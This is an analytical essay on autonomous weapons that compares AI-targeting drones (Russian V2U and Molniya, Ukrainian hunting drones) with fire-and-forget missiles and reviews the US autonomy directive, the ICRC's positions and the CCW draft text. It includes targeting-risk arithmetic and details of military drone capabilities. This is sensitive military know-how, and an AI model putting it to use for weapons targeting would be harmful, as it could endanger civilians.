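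Those drones had no modem, so nobody could have steered them after launch, but they could have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing their own targets. To tell which, analysts rely on the software and on how the drones behave. Bondar says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, one of the model families that Liezenga and colleagues tested. The drone's developers have presumably trained the model on their own pictures, and its error rate is unknown.

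Bondar also cites a report from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones chose the target themselves. But drones intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so somebody may have redirected the seven. Bondar acknowledges that the claim that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings is an inference from pictures.

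CSIS does not describe these systems consistently. Its summary published with Bondar's study says Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are easier to reconcile if "true end-to-end edge autonomy" means that a machine takes a general goal and works out for itself how to achieve it, since a drone can fall well short of that and still pick a lorry to hit.

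In 2026 the V2U's computer turned up in Molniya drones, which suggests that you can't tell much about how autonomous a drone is from the type of aircraft. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who believes Russia is using the V2U to train its model.

On 6 July 2026, one of these drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives the Ukrainian investigators' account. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall on its way to the target and exploded.

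Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian outlet in exile, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could see the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of targets. The pictures and code are stronger evidence than a missing antenna because they directly concern the choice of target. However, reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the published report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

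Both reports call the drone fully autonomous, but it might count as semi-autonomous under the US autonomy directive, because operators had picked the gas station and the station's tanks are a small, specific group. A V2U that roams until it finds a vehicle leaves much more of the targeting decision to its software. Better target recognition would probably not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia, because the planners had chosen a gas station in a city and the drone crashed before it reached the tanks.

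## Do the reasons for fire-and-forget carry over to such weapons?

A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked does roughly what a fire-and-forget missile does. A drone that finds a vehicle on its own also chooses the target. The reasons that persuaded militaries to stop guiding missiles after launch might support both kinds of drone or only one, so for each reason we need to ask separately whether it supports letting the weapon finish an attack and whether it supports letting the weapon choose the target.

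### The reasons

Protecting the crew was the best-documented reason for fire-and-forget missiles, but it is often a weak reason for letting drones pick their own targets. A gunner guiding a Dragon missile had to stay in view of the tank. The pilot of a Zozulia, a heavy Ukrainian attack drone, can sit in a control room anywhere in the country and fly it over satellite internet, as Farrell reports in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026). Letting the drone pick its own targets would not make that pilot any safer. Pilots of short-range drones are in more danger, because they work close to the front and their transmissions may give them away, but even they could stop transmitting once they had marked a target.

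CSIS points out that when a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft. The scale of that rescue is a good reason to send aircraft without crews, but it has little to do with whether a person or a machine picks the targets.

Jamming was a poor reason for making the Javelin or the AMRAAM fire-and-forget, but it is now probably the best reason for letting a drone finish an attack alone. Most drones in Ukraine crash or drift off if they lose their radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that navigation software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit takes an average of about seven drones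 without the software and 1.3 with it, which roughly fits CSIS's other finding that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Some of the gain comes from making up for tired or poorly trained pilots rather than from overcoming jamming.

However, people had chosen these drones' targets. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the same research, describes software that takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The figures are therefore good evidence for letting a drone finish an attack under jamming, but almost no evidence about letting it choose a target.

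Jamming is a reason to let the weapon choose its target only if the link fails before a target appears, and how often that happens depends on the enemy. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that Russian jamming has not kept pace with Ukrainian drones, because AI guidance removes the need for a link. But an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, interviewed in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, describes drones that fly up to 250 kilometres with Starlink satellite links on board. The officer estimates that jamming makes up only about 10 per cent of efforts to stop drones, with the rest including nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns. The two accounts are compatible if the link usually lasts long enough for an operator to approve a target and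 the software handles the final dive. An enemy that could block satellite links might cut the link before the operator can do so. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US autonomy directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the United States is preparing for such an enemy in the Indo-Pacific.

The wish to attack many targets at once carries over better than any other reason. Once software does the steering, the slow part is watching the video and deciding what to hit, which is a reason to let software choose the targets too. The Azov officer says AI lets the unit launch several drones together and coordinate them, with one watching a target while another hits it. But an operator usually still decides on the strike, so the unit gets much of the benefit without handing that decision to software.

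Long range is a reason to choose the target after launch. A lorry 200 kilometres away will have moved by the time a drone arrives, so a choice made at launch would be out of date. Either the weapon or a person using a datalink could make that choice. Long range is also a reason to let the drone complete the attack without human control, since hills or the curve of the Earth can block the datalink as the drone descends.

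Cost is now a stronger reason for autonomy than it was for the AMRAAM. The Nvidia computer that investigators found in Russian drones sells for a few hundred dollars, and RSIS puts the price of Ukraine's intermediate-range drones in the thousands. But datalinks have become affordable too. The Azov officer says that modifying short-range drones to strike far behind the front did not make them more expensive, so cost, one of the old objections to putting a datalink on LOCAAS, is now a much weaker objection.

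Cheap drones also remove an old restraint. Deveraux notes that commanders hesitated to waste an expensive hunting weapon on a target they had not located. Commanders need less confidence to send a drone that costs a few thousand dollars.

### The conditions

The conditions that limited missiles mostly hold for a drone finishing an attack on a marked target. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the Hornet, an American-made drone that Azov uses, can acquire a target from an average distance of 300–500 metres and then dive on it autonomously. At an assumed 30 metres per second, the dive takes 10 to 17 seconds, about as long as a Javelin's flight. The camera is on the target throughout, so the drone has little need to search.

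A weapon that finds its own targets fails several of the conditions by design. Nobody has picked the target, and the weapon is useful because it can search a wide area for a long time.

It may also be hard to predict what a learned targeting system will attack. Older seekers made mistakes too, but users could learn the physics that caused them, for example that a large radar echo attracts a radar-guided missile. Retraining can change how a learned model behaves, and the enemy can alter the model's input. Russian crews have painted military lorries with white zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls to mislead Ukraine's drones. If the paint works, developers may lower the drones' confidence threshold for attacking, which would make them more likely to attack civilian lorries as well.

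Whether civilians are nearby depends on how people use the weapon, as it did with missiles. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he finds it easier to imagine a weapon that reliably recognises ships or aircraft than one that recognises combatants. The site of the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia was not a clean battlefield in this sense, because the planners chose a gas station in a city. Bondar calls the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

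| | Finishing an attack on a marked target | Choosing the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason: crew survival | Weak if the pilot is far away | Weak |
| Reason: jamming | Strong | Strong only if the link fails before a target appears |
| Reason: many targets | Strong | Strong, but operators can approve targets that software suggests |
| Reason: range | Helps if terrain blocks the link | Supports a later choice, by a person or the weapon |
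| Reason: cost | Strong, with fewer drones per hit | Mixed, since links are cheap too |
| Condition: a person chose the target | Holds | Fails |
| Condition: short flight | Holds, with seconds to a minute or so unguided | Fails if the weapon hunts for hours |
| Condition: small search area | Holds | Depends on the limits its users set |
| Condition: predictable seeker | Matters less, since a pilot has looked | Often fails for learned systems |
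| Condition: few civilians | Depends on use | Depends on use |

### A drone loses its link after the pilot marks a vehicle

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection, according to Just Security. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment told 24 Kanal in August 2026 that Ukrainian drones increasingly finish their missions this way.

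The case for fire-and-forget missiles applies here almost unchanged. According to CSIS, drones in combat recognise targets at an average distance of 1 kilometre, and at up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 30 metres per second, a drone takes 33 to 67 seconds to fly that far. Somebody could walk up to the target vehicle in that time, but the same is true of many missiles. Preventing the drone from finishing its attack would also carry risk, because a drone that loses its pilot still comes down somewhere with its explosives on board.

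The comparison fails if the vehicle the pilot marked drives behind a barn and the software starts following a tractor on the other side, because nobody has looked at the tractor. To stay within the precedent, the drone has to break off its attack when it loses the marked vehicle. That may be difficult for simple software that follows a moving shape without recognising what it is. The drone should also break off if its link fails before the pilot has marked anything.

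### A swarm arrives after the tanks have scattered

The brigade in Just Security's example sent its drones after a particular formation, which broke up while they were on their way. Just Security writes that letting the drones search for single tanks would "arguably break the chain of human judgment". It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the attacks on those tanks broke the law.

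Two of the old conditions no longer hold here. The group of tanks that a person chose as the target has broken up, and after 20 minutes the tanks could be anywhere in about 450 square kilometres. Other conditions hold better than they would in a hunt for lorries. Civilians don't drive tanks, so the main danger is to friendly crews and to enemy crews who are surrendering, and a commander can at least find out where the friendly tanks are.

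A new sighting made only two minutes before the drones arrive would shrink the area the tanks could be in from 450 square kilometres to 4.5. A commander who received it could choose the tanks again. Without a new sighting, the drones would have to turn back or crash to stay within the original decision.

The commander could also plan for this by authorising attacks for five minutes on any tank within 2 kilometres of the last sighting. That might be a reasonable order, but "any tank" is a class of target, so the weapon would probably count as autonomous under the US directive and need senior review.

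### A munition hunts lorries for hours

Azov's campaign against Russian supply lines comes close to this case. Ukrainian units divide the roads among themselves and send drones to their sections in what the Azov officer calls "hunting mode". Intelligence staff set the target priorities, such as a certain type of vehicle carrying a certain type of cargo. The software can recognise a target and attack it without an operator, but under the unit's policy an operator decides whether to attack. RSIS reports that analysts counted 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

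Without the operator, these drones would fail most of the conditions. Lorries are also a bad target for a weapon that selects its own, because civilians drive them too. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid autonomous attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, though he worries that allowing only the most distinctive targets would make the weapons less useful.

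The campaign is some evidence that a military can hunt targets effectively at long range while still requiring human approval. That evidence comes largely from one anonymous officer, who says only that a person "usually" takes the final decision. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own, according to a former defence minister cited by Meduza.

The type of target can matter more than the length of the search. A munition that hunts air defence radars for the same number of hours is much easier to justify, because few civilian objects emit similar signals. Deveraux calls attacks on air defences the most straightforward mission for hunting weapons.

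### Missiles already choose

Some accepted missiles already choose among objects, which makes it hard to separate these weapons from missiles. Horowitz imagines a missile that a pilot fires where communications don't work. It switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks, and nobody can override it. He argues that commanders and pilots make the same decisions as they would with an AMRAAM, and "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter." A rule against this missile could leave pilots with an older one that is worse at telling aircraft apart.

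Land munitions raise the same problem. Each SADARM submunition picked its own vehicle in Iraq in 2003. The US Army also developed, but never fielded, a missile with 13 submunitions that would each listen and look for moving vehicles. In 2018 the American delegation to the UN argued that an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be comparable to artillery. This is persuasive, since shells would hit whatever was in the complex anyway.

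Horowitz is right about his missile if the pilot fires it at a particular aircraft on the radar, but he doesn't say whether the pilot has one in mind. A pilot who fires into an area of sky to hit whatever appears there has made a different decision, however good the seeker is. The American comparison with artillery likewise works only while the whole area is a military objective, so it doesn't apply to a public road.

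Even so, there is no sharp line between a pilot who has one aircraft in mind and a pilot who has none. A pilot who saw something on the radar three minutes ago falls somewhere between the two.

A rule can still be reasonable without a sharp line if the difference in degree is large enough. Suppose two weapons each mistake one harmless vehicle in 1,000 for a target. A SADARM submunition searches about 0.02 square kilometres, so with one harmless vehicle per square kilometre, its chance of attacking one is about one in 50,000. A drone that watches a road for three hours while 200 harmless vehicles pass each hour sees 600. If it finds no real target first, its chance of attacking a harmless vehicle is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45 per cent, which is more than 20,000 times as high.

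Any particular time limit would be somewhat arbitrary, like the cluster-munition treaty's limit of fewer than ten submunitions. But existing weapons leave a gap where one could be set. Submunitions search for seconds and a Harpoon flies for about six minutes, while a Harpy can search for two and a half hours. The limit would have to apply only to the time a weapon spends searching for targets, because a limit on total flight time would also cover cruise missiles that fly for hours to a fixed building.

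A limit on each weapon would also be easy to get around. Twelve drones that each watch the road for 15 minutes, one after another, see the same 600 vehicles as one drone that watches for three hours, so the limit has to cover the whole mission. Variety is harder to limit than time or area because it has no natural unit. "Tracked vehicles" is narrower than "vehicles", but nobody can say by how much, so a list of permitted targets would be more workable than a number.

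CAPTOR and the radar-hunting munition illustrate that differences in degree can't show every long search is wrong. But those differences can justify a general limit on long searches, with exceptions for distinctive targets in places with few civilians. People who think a machine should never decide who dies need a separate argument, because their objection would apply to a ten-second search too.

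### Would an abort repair the failed conditions?

Letting an operator abort the attack seems the natural way to make up for a wider and longer search, but it requires a communications link, and jamming is the best reason for building weapons that can work without one. The US directive partly addresses this problem. According to Deveraux, it requires a weapon that can neither finish within its limits nor reach anyone for new instructions to destroy itself or return to base. He considers this an extra burden for units with poor communications, but it still protects people when the link fails.

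Even with a working link, a person supervising a Hornet that chose its own targets might have only 10 to 17 seconds between lock-on and impact, and wouldn't know in advance when those seconds would come. With more drones, possible targets may also have to wait to be checked. Suppose each check takes ten seconds and each drone finds a possible target every five minutes on average. An operator with 15 drones is then busy half the time. If the possible targets turn up at random, the average wait before the operator gets to one is ρs/(2(1 − ρ)), where s is the checking time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. That is 5 seconds with 15 drones and 45 seconds with 27.

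A lorry may escape if the drones must wait 45 seconds for an operator's approval, whereas if the operator has only a veto, the drones will have hit it by then. The most important condition was that a person chose the target. The power to abort does not restore that condition, because an operator who merely fails to object has not chosen the target in any useful sense.

Narrower limits on the search don't require a link to an operator. If the drone over the road stops searching after 15 minutes instead of three hours, it passes about 50 harmless vehicles, and the chance that it attacks one falls from 45 to 5 per cent. However, it will also miss more real targets, and no person will have chosen the particular target it hits.

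Another option is to require a commander to renew the mission at set intervals, say every 15 minutes, so that the drone stops if it receives no renewal. Deveraux's proposed planning checklist includes the length of time a weapon may operate without human contact. But a commander who keeps renewing the mission without learning anything new ends up with the same 45 per cent risk after three hours. Renewal helps when somebody has noticed a change, such as refugees starting to use the road.

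| Safeguard | If the link fails | One person, many weapons | Does a person choose the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abort | The attack goes ahead | Warnings come too late | No |
| Narrower limits | They still apply | No difference | No |
| Regular renewal | The weapon stops at the next deadline | Manageable | No |
| Approval of each target | The weapon starts no new attacks | Some targets escape | Yes |

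Having an operator approve each target comes closest to restoring the missile user's choice. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, cites a report in the German newspaper BILD that the Hornet's software highlights and ranks objects, and that an operator then approves some of them before the drone strikes. How useful this approval is depends on what the operator can see. One user, praising the software, told Radio Svoboda that you may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. An operator who can't make out the vehicle inside the square is mostly trusting the software. To show the operator more, the drone would need to fly closer or send a better picture, which takes time and gives the enemy a chance to shoot it down.

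Approval also works only as long as the military requires it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator has to make the final decision. LB.ua reports that the Bumblebee, a drone used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, can work with or without a pilot. The Azov officer also says the whole process could run without a person "if necessary". Azov could drop its approval rule by changing its policy, without buying new drones.

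## What limits are states now writing, and do they match the old conditions?

An international agreement or a military-wide rule is harder to abandon than one unit's policy. The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and governments meeting in Geneva have been drafting text since 2024 that could become an international agreement.

### The American limit on time and area

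The US autonomy directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. The Department of Defense added the limit on area in 2023. The 2012 version limited only time, and it allowed a weapon to "seek" an operator's input, which the weapon could do without getting an answer. The current version requires the weapon to "obtain" that input.

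A Javelin needs no special equipment to comply with limits on time and area, because it hits something within about 15 seconds. A drone that searches for targets for hours needs a clock, a way to determine its position, and software that makes it stop. The clock is more dependable than the positioning system, since an enemy who jams satellite navigation may leave the drone unable to detect that it has left its permitted area.

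The directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander can order a drone to hunt lorries across a province for six hours, and the drone will be within the limits in its order. A Harpoon ran out of fuel after about six minutes, and no commander could extend that time.

The directive also doesn't require a person to be able to stop the weapon. It requires a weapon that is out of contact to end the attack, but not to destroy itself or fly home, which Deveraux suggests.

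The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closer to requiring an abort. They call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read literally, this counts against a missile with a learned seeker and no datalink, but not the same missile with hand-written software. But the principle does not specify who or what must disengage the system, so a missile might comply by aborting its own attack, as Storm Shadow does when its camera finds no match.

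### Senior review and how to avoid it

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, and that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to things it should not hit. Before fielding, they check that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that developers can correct its software quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data.

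A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This test is awkward for learned systems because a unit that retrained its drones every week could argue that no single update was substantial, even if little of the approved model was left after a year. The directive requires appropriate testing of later changes, but senior officials might not see the results.

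Semi-autonomous weapons, including ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, are exempt from the review. Supervised defences that shoot at incoming missiles and other objects are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

A weapon loses the semi-autonomous exemption if it also has a mode in which its users intend it to choose targets. An American version of the Azov drones would probably need the review by senior officials even if its operators normally approved every strike. If commanders later wanted to drop the approval rule, those officials would already have examined the drone's autonomous mode.

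The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the legal part of the review to be waived, but the 2023 version does. This may make little difference in practice, because another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, also requires legal reviews. A weapon with a waiver must also still comply with the general rule on time and area, although the senior officials may not have checked that it can.

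Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell its defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The public learns much less, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. When a reporter asked about them in 2023, a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

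### The missing sentence about lost links

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) included a sentence requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications failed or got worse, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A 2017 reissue made only administrative changes. The 2023 version omits the sentence and mentions poor communications only in a list of possible causes of failure.

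The old sentence fits the fire-and-forget precedent almost exactly, because it allowed a drone to finish attacking a marked vehicle but not to look for another.

Removing it makes little difference to a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link. Senior officials could approve such a drone under the 2012 version, and the 2023 version requires the same kind of review because the drone has an autonomous mode.

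The removal matters more for a drone that changes targets by accident. If its link fails and its tracking software slips from the marked lorry to a tractor, the drone can still count as semi-autonomous and skip the review, because nobody intended it to attack the tractor. In 2012 designers had to prevent this specific behaviour, but now they must reduce its risk to an acceptable level, as they must for many other failures.

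In 2023 an official told the Department of Defense's news service that the new version was "a clarification, not a major change". That is fair for most of the text, which keeps the old structure and adds the limit on area. But the Pentagon also dropped its only rule written specifically for a broken communications link, shortly before jamming became the best reason to let drones finish attacks on their own.

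### The 90-day update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one without making it public.

The memorandum requires the updated directive to be consistent with a general policy that military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It contains nothing about fire-and-forget weapons, lost links or ending an attack.

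A strict reading of that definition would rule out a drone that picks its own targets without a communications link, because nobody can monitor it during the flight. A looser reading would let the Pentagon correct the software between flights instead. The looser reading is more likely to prevail, since the memorandum's main aim is to speed up AI adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

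The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let an enemy or a company, including the manufacturer, disable AI that American forces depend on. The military can still have its own off switch.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hurried update. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to the United States. This danger was rarely raised about missiles.

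Gallego says the existing directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". This is true only in that a weapon may end its own attack.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules for the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. The rules have no legal force until both houses pass the bill and the president signs it, and the final act may differ.

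The same article reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The weapons safeguard depends on who chooses the target, but because a supplier set it, it covers only that company's products.

### What the ICRC wants

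Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to limit what types of target autonomous weapons may attack, and how long, over what area and on what scale they may operate. It also wants the weapons kept out of places where civilians are present, and supervised by a person who can intervene and deactivate them in time. Its 2021 position gave no figures for duration or area.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two stricter rules in the text governments were then negotiating. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire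 these weapons.

The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many other objects become lawful targets only through their use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon activated while the soldiers were on board might strike after they had left.

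This rule would have barred autonomous weapons from attacking the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, whatever its military use at the time, and the merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, despite its military cargo. A person could still attack such a ship with an ordinary missile if the attack was lawful. The restriction compensates for the lack of a human check on an autonomous weapon's target just before the attack.

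### The draft text in Geneva

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of experts from CCW member states tried to agree on "elements" of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. An early 2025 draft included limits on the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation", according to Article 36 (2025). That list is nearly identical to the ICRC's.

By December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, had clauses on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and on deactivating a weapon in time or having it destroy itself. It also restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

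The ICRC regretted that the July 2026 draft no longer contained that restriction. The draft still prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also required testing in realistic and varied conditions, and human judgement and control, with four specific measures to achieve them.

The group had to agree by consensus, which made it hard to keep any clause that a few governments disliked. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text on 3 September, a day and a half before the talks ended. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that countries already had. Austria and Brazil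 regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward, while Australia, Japan and South Korea broadly supported it.

The group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

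The CCW's review conference was to make the next decision in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. That slim majority is not enough, because the CCW works by consensus.

According to the United Nations transcript, the draft report the chair presented on 3 September asked the conference to endorse the elements and decide how the group's work should continue. The ICRC urged governments to go further and negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. France and Portugal accepted the draft but stressed that it was not itself a treaty.

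### How the limits work together

The proposed limits on time, area, scale and targets can seem repetitive, but each one reduces a different part of the same risk. Suppose m drones each fly at speed v for time T and examine a strip of ground of width w. There are d harmless vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes each one for a target with probability p. If the drones search different ground and find no real targets first, the expected number of wrong attacks is

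E = m × v × w × T × d × p.

A limit on scale reduces m, and a limit on duration reduces T. A limit on area caps the total ground the drones cover. Restricting the weapon to distinctive targets reduces p, and keeping it away from civilians reduces d.

The table is based on drones that fly at 30 metres per second and examine a strip 200 metres wide, with one harmless vehicle per square kilometre. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 1 − exp(−E).

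| Mission | Error rate | Ground searched | Chance of a wrong attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 drones for 2 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 2,160 km² | 88% |
| 50 drones for 15 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 270 km² | 24% |
| 50 drones for 2 hours, more distinctive targets | 1 in 10,000 | 2,160 km² | 19% |
| 5 drones for 15 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 27 km² | 3% |

A limit on duration alone still leaves a risk of about one in four, because 50 drones can cover a lot of ground in 15 minutes. Limits on area and duration also reduce different risks. When vehicles are parked in a field, a small area keeps the number of possible mistakes low however long the drones stay. On a busy road, new vehicles keep arriving, so limiting the time matters more.

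### Do they match the old conditions?

Most of the proposed limits correspond to something that once kept fire-and-forget missiles within bounds:

| Proposed limit | What did this job for missiles | How close is the match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Short flights | Close, but fuel set the old limit and commanders would set the new one |
| Area | A small acquisition basket | Close, if the weapon can navigate |
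| Scale | Usually one strike per missile | Close |
| Target types | Seekers suited to ships, aircraft, radars or armour | Close for the ICRC's rule, weaker without it |
| No civilians nearby | Use at sea and in the air | Close for the ICRC's proposal |
| Human judgement and control | A person chose the target | Loose, since a person might only activate the weapon |
| Supervision and deactivation | Usually nothing | Goes further than the old conditions |

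The proposed ban on targeting people also matches an old condition, though for missiles the technology set that limit. The seekers in the Harpoon, the AMRAAM and the HARM could not search for people, so no rule was needed. One is needed now because cameras and machine-learning software make such searches possible.

The new limits differ most from the old conditions on whether a person chooses the target, which was the most important of those conditions. The American directive uses this question only to decide which weapons need a senior review, and a weapon can be approved without a person choosing its targets. The draft text also covers weapons that select their own targets, and is meant to make their use acceptable in other ways.

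Some of those other ways may be good enough. A weapon that searched for warships in a small, empty area of sea for five minutes would be much like a Harpoon, even if nobody had picked a particular ship. But the drafters have not put numbers on the limits, so the same rules could allow a search lasting hours.

The requirement for supervision and deactivation has the opposite problem, because most missiles never allowed either. The ICRC has a reasonable argument for the requirement, since more can change after activation the longer a weapon searches. That argument is much weaker for a weapon that searches for ten seconds.

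### Which existing missiles would the rules ban?

A rule that every weapon must let a person deactivate it in flight would ban the Javelin, the Harpoon and most other fire-and-forget missiles. Drafters avoid this mainly by how they define an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A Javelin gunner selects the tank before firing, so the missile falls outside the definition.

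Other existing weapons are harder to exclude. A "maddog" AMRAAM, the submunitions in a SMArt 155 shell and a Harpy all arguably select their own targets. Whether they also "identify" them depends on how much recognition that word requires. A very demanding interpretation would, oddly, exempt the crudest seekers, which home on whatever gives the strongest signal.

A weapon that falls under the definition can still be legal, because drafters offer more than one way to comply. The December draft's deactivation clause allows self-destruction as an alternative, and the submunitions in the SMArt 155 artillery shell already have that feature. The American directive lets a weapon end its own attack when it can't reach an operator. Without such alternatives, a duty to let a person intervene could ban the SMArt 155, which the cluster-munition treaty deliberately allows.

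Much therefore depends on the definition, and negotiators were still arguing about it at the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate paper from the chair, dated 31 August, on the definition paragraph alone. Three days later the chair asked delegates not to discuss the paragraph yet because his team was still thinking about it. The ICRC had warned governments not to narrow the definition, since no other rule in the text would apply to a weapon outside it.

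The December draft covers a weapon that *can* select targets without intervention, so it would include a drone with that ability even if its operators normally approve each strike. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what its users *intend* it to attack, which they can easily change and others would find hard to check.

### The case against new rules

Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough, and the United States has preferred non-binding principles to a treaty. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. A treaty that went further might ban weapons that are more accurate than the ones they replace. Horowitz's missile with a smarter seeker is an example, at least if the pilot fires it at a particular aircraft.

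The American memorandum also accuses rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and concludes that the United States should adopt AI faster. A government that expects its enemies to break a treaty has some reason not to sign it, particularly since nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether its software picks the targets.

The United States already limits its own weapons to operating within an intended time and area, so a treaty with the same rule would require little new from American engineers. But it would prevent a president from ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the rule in 90 days.
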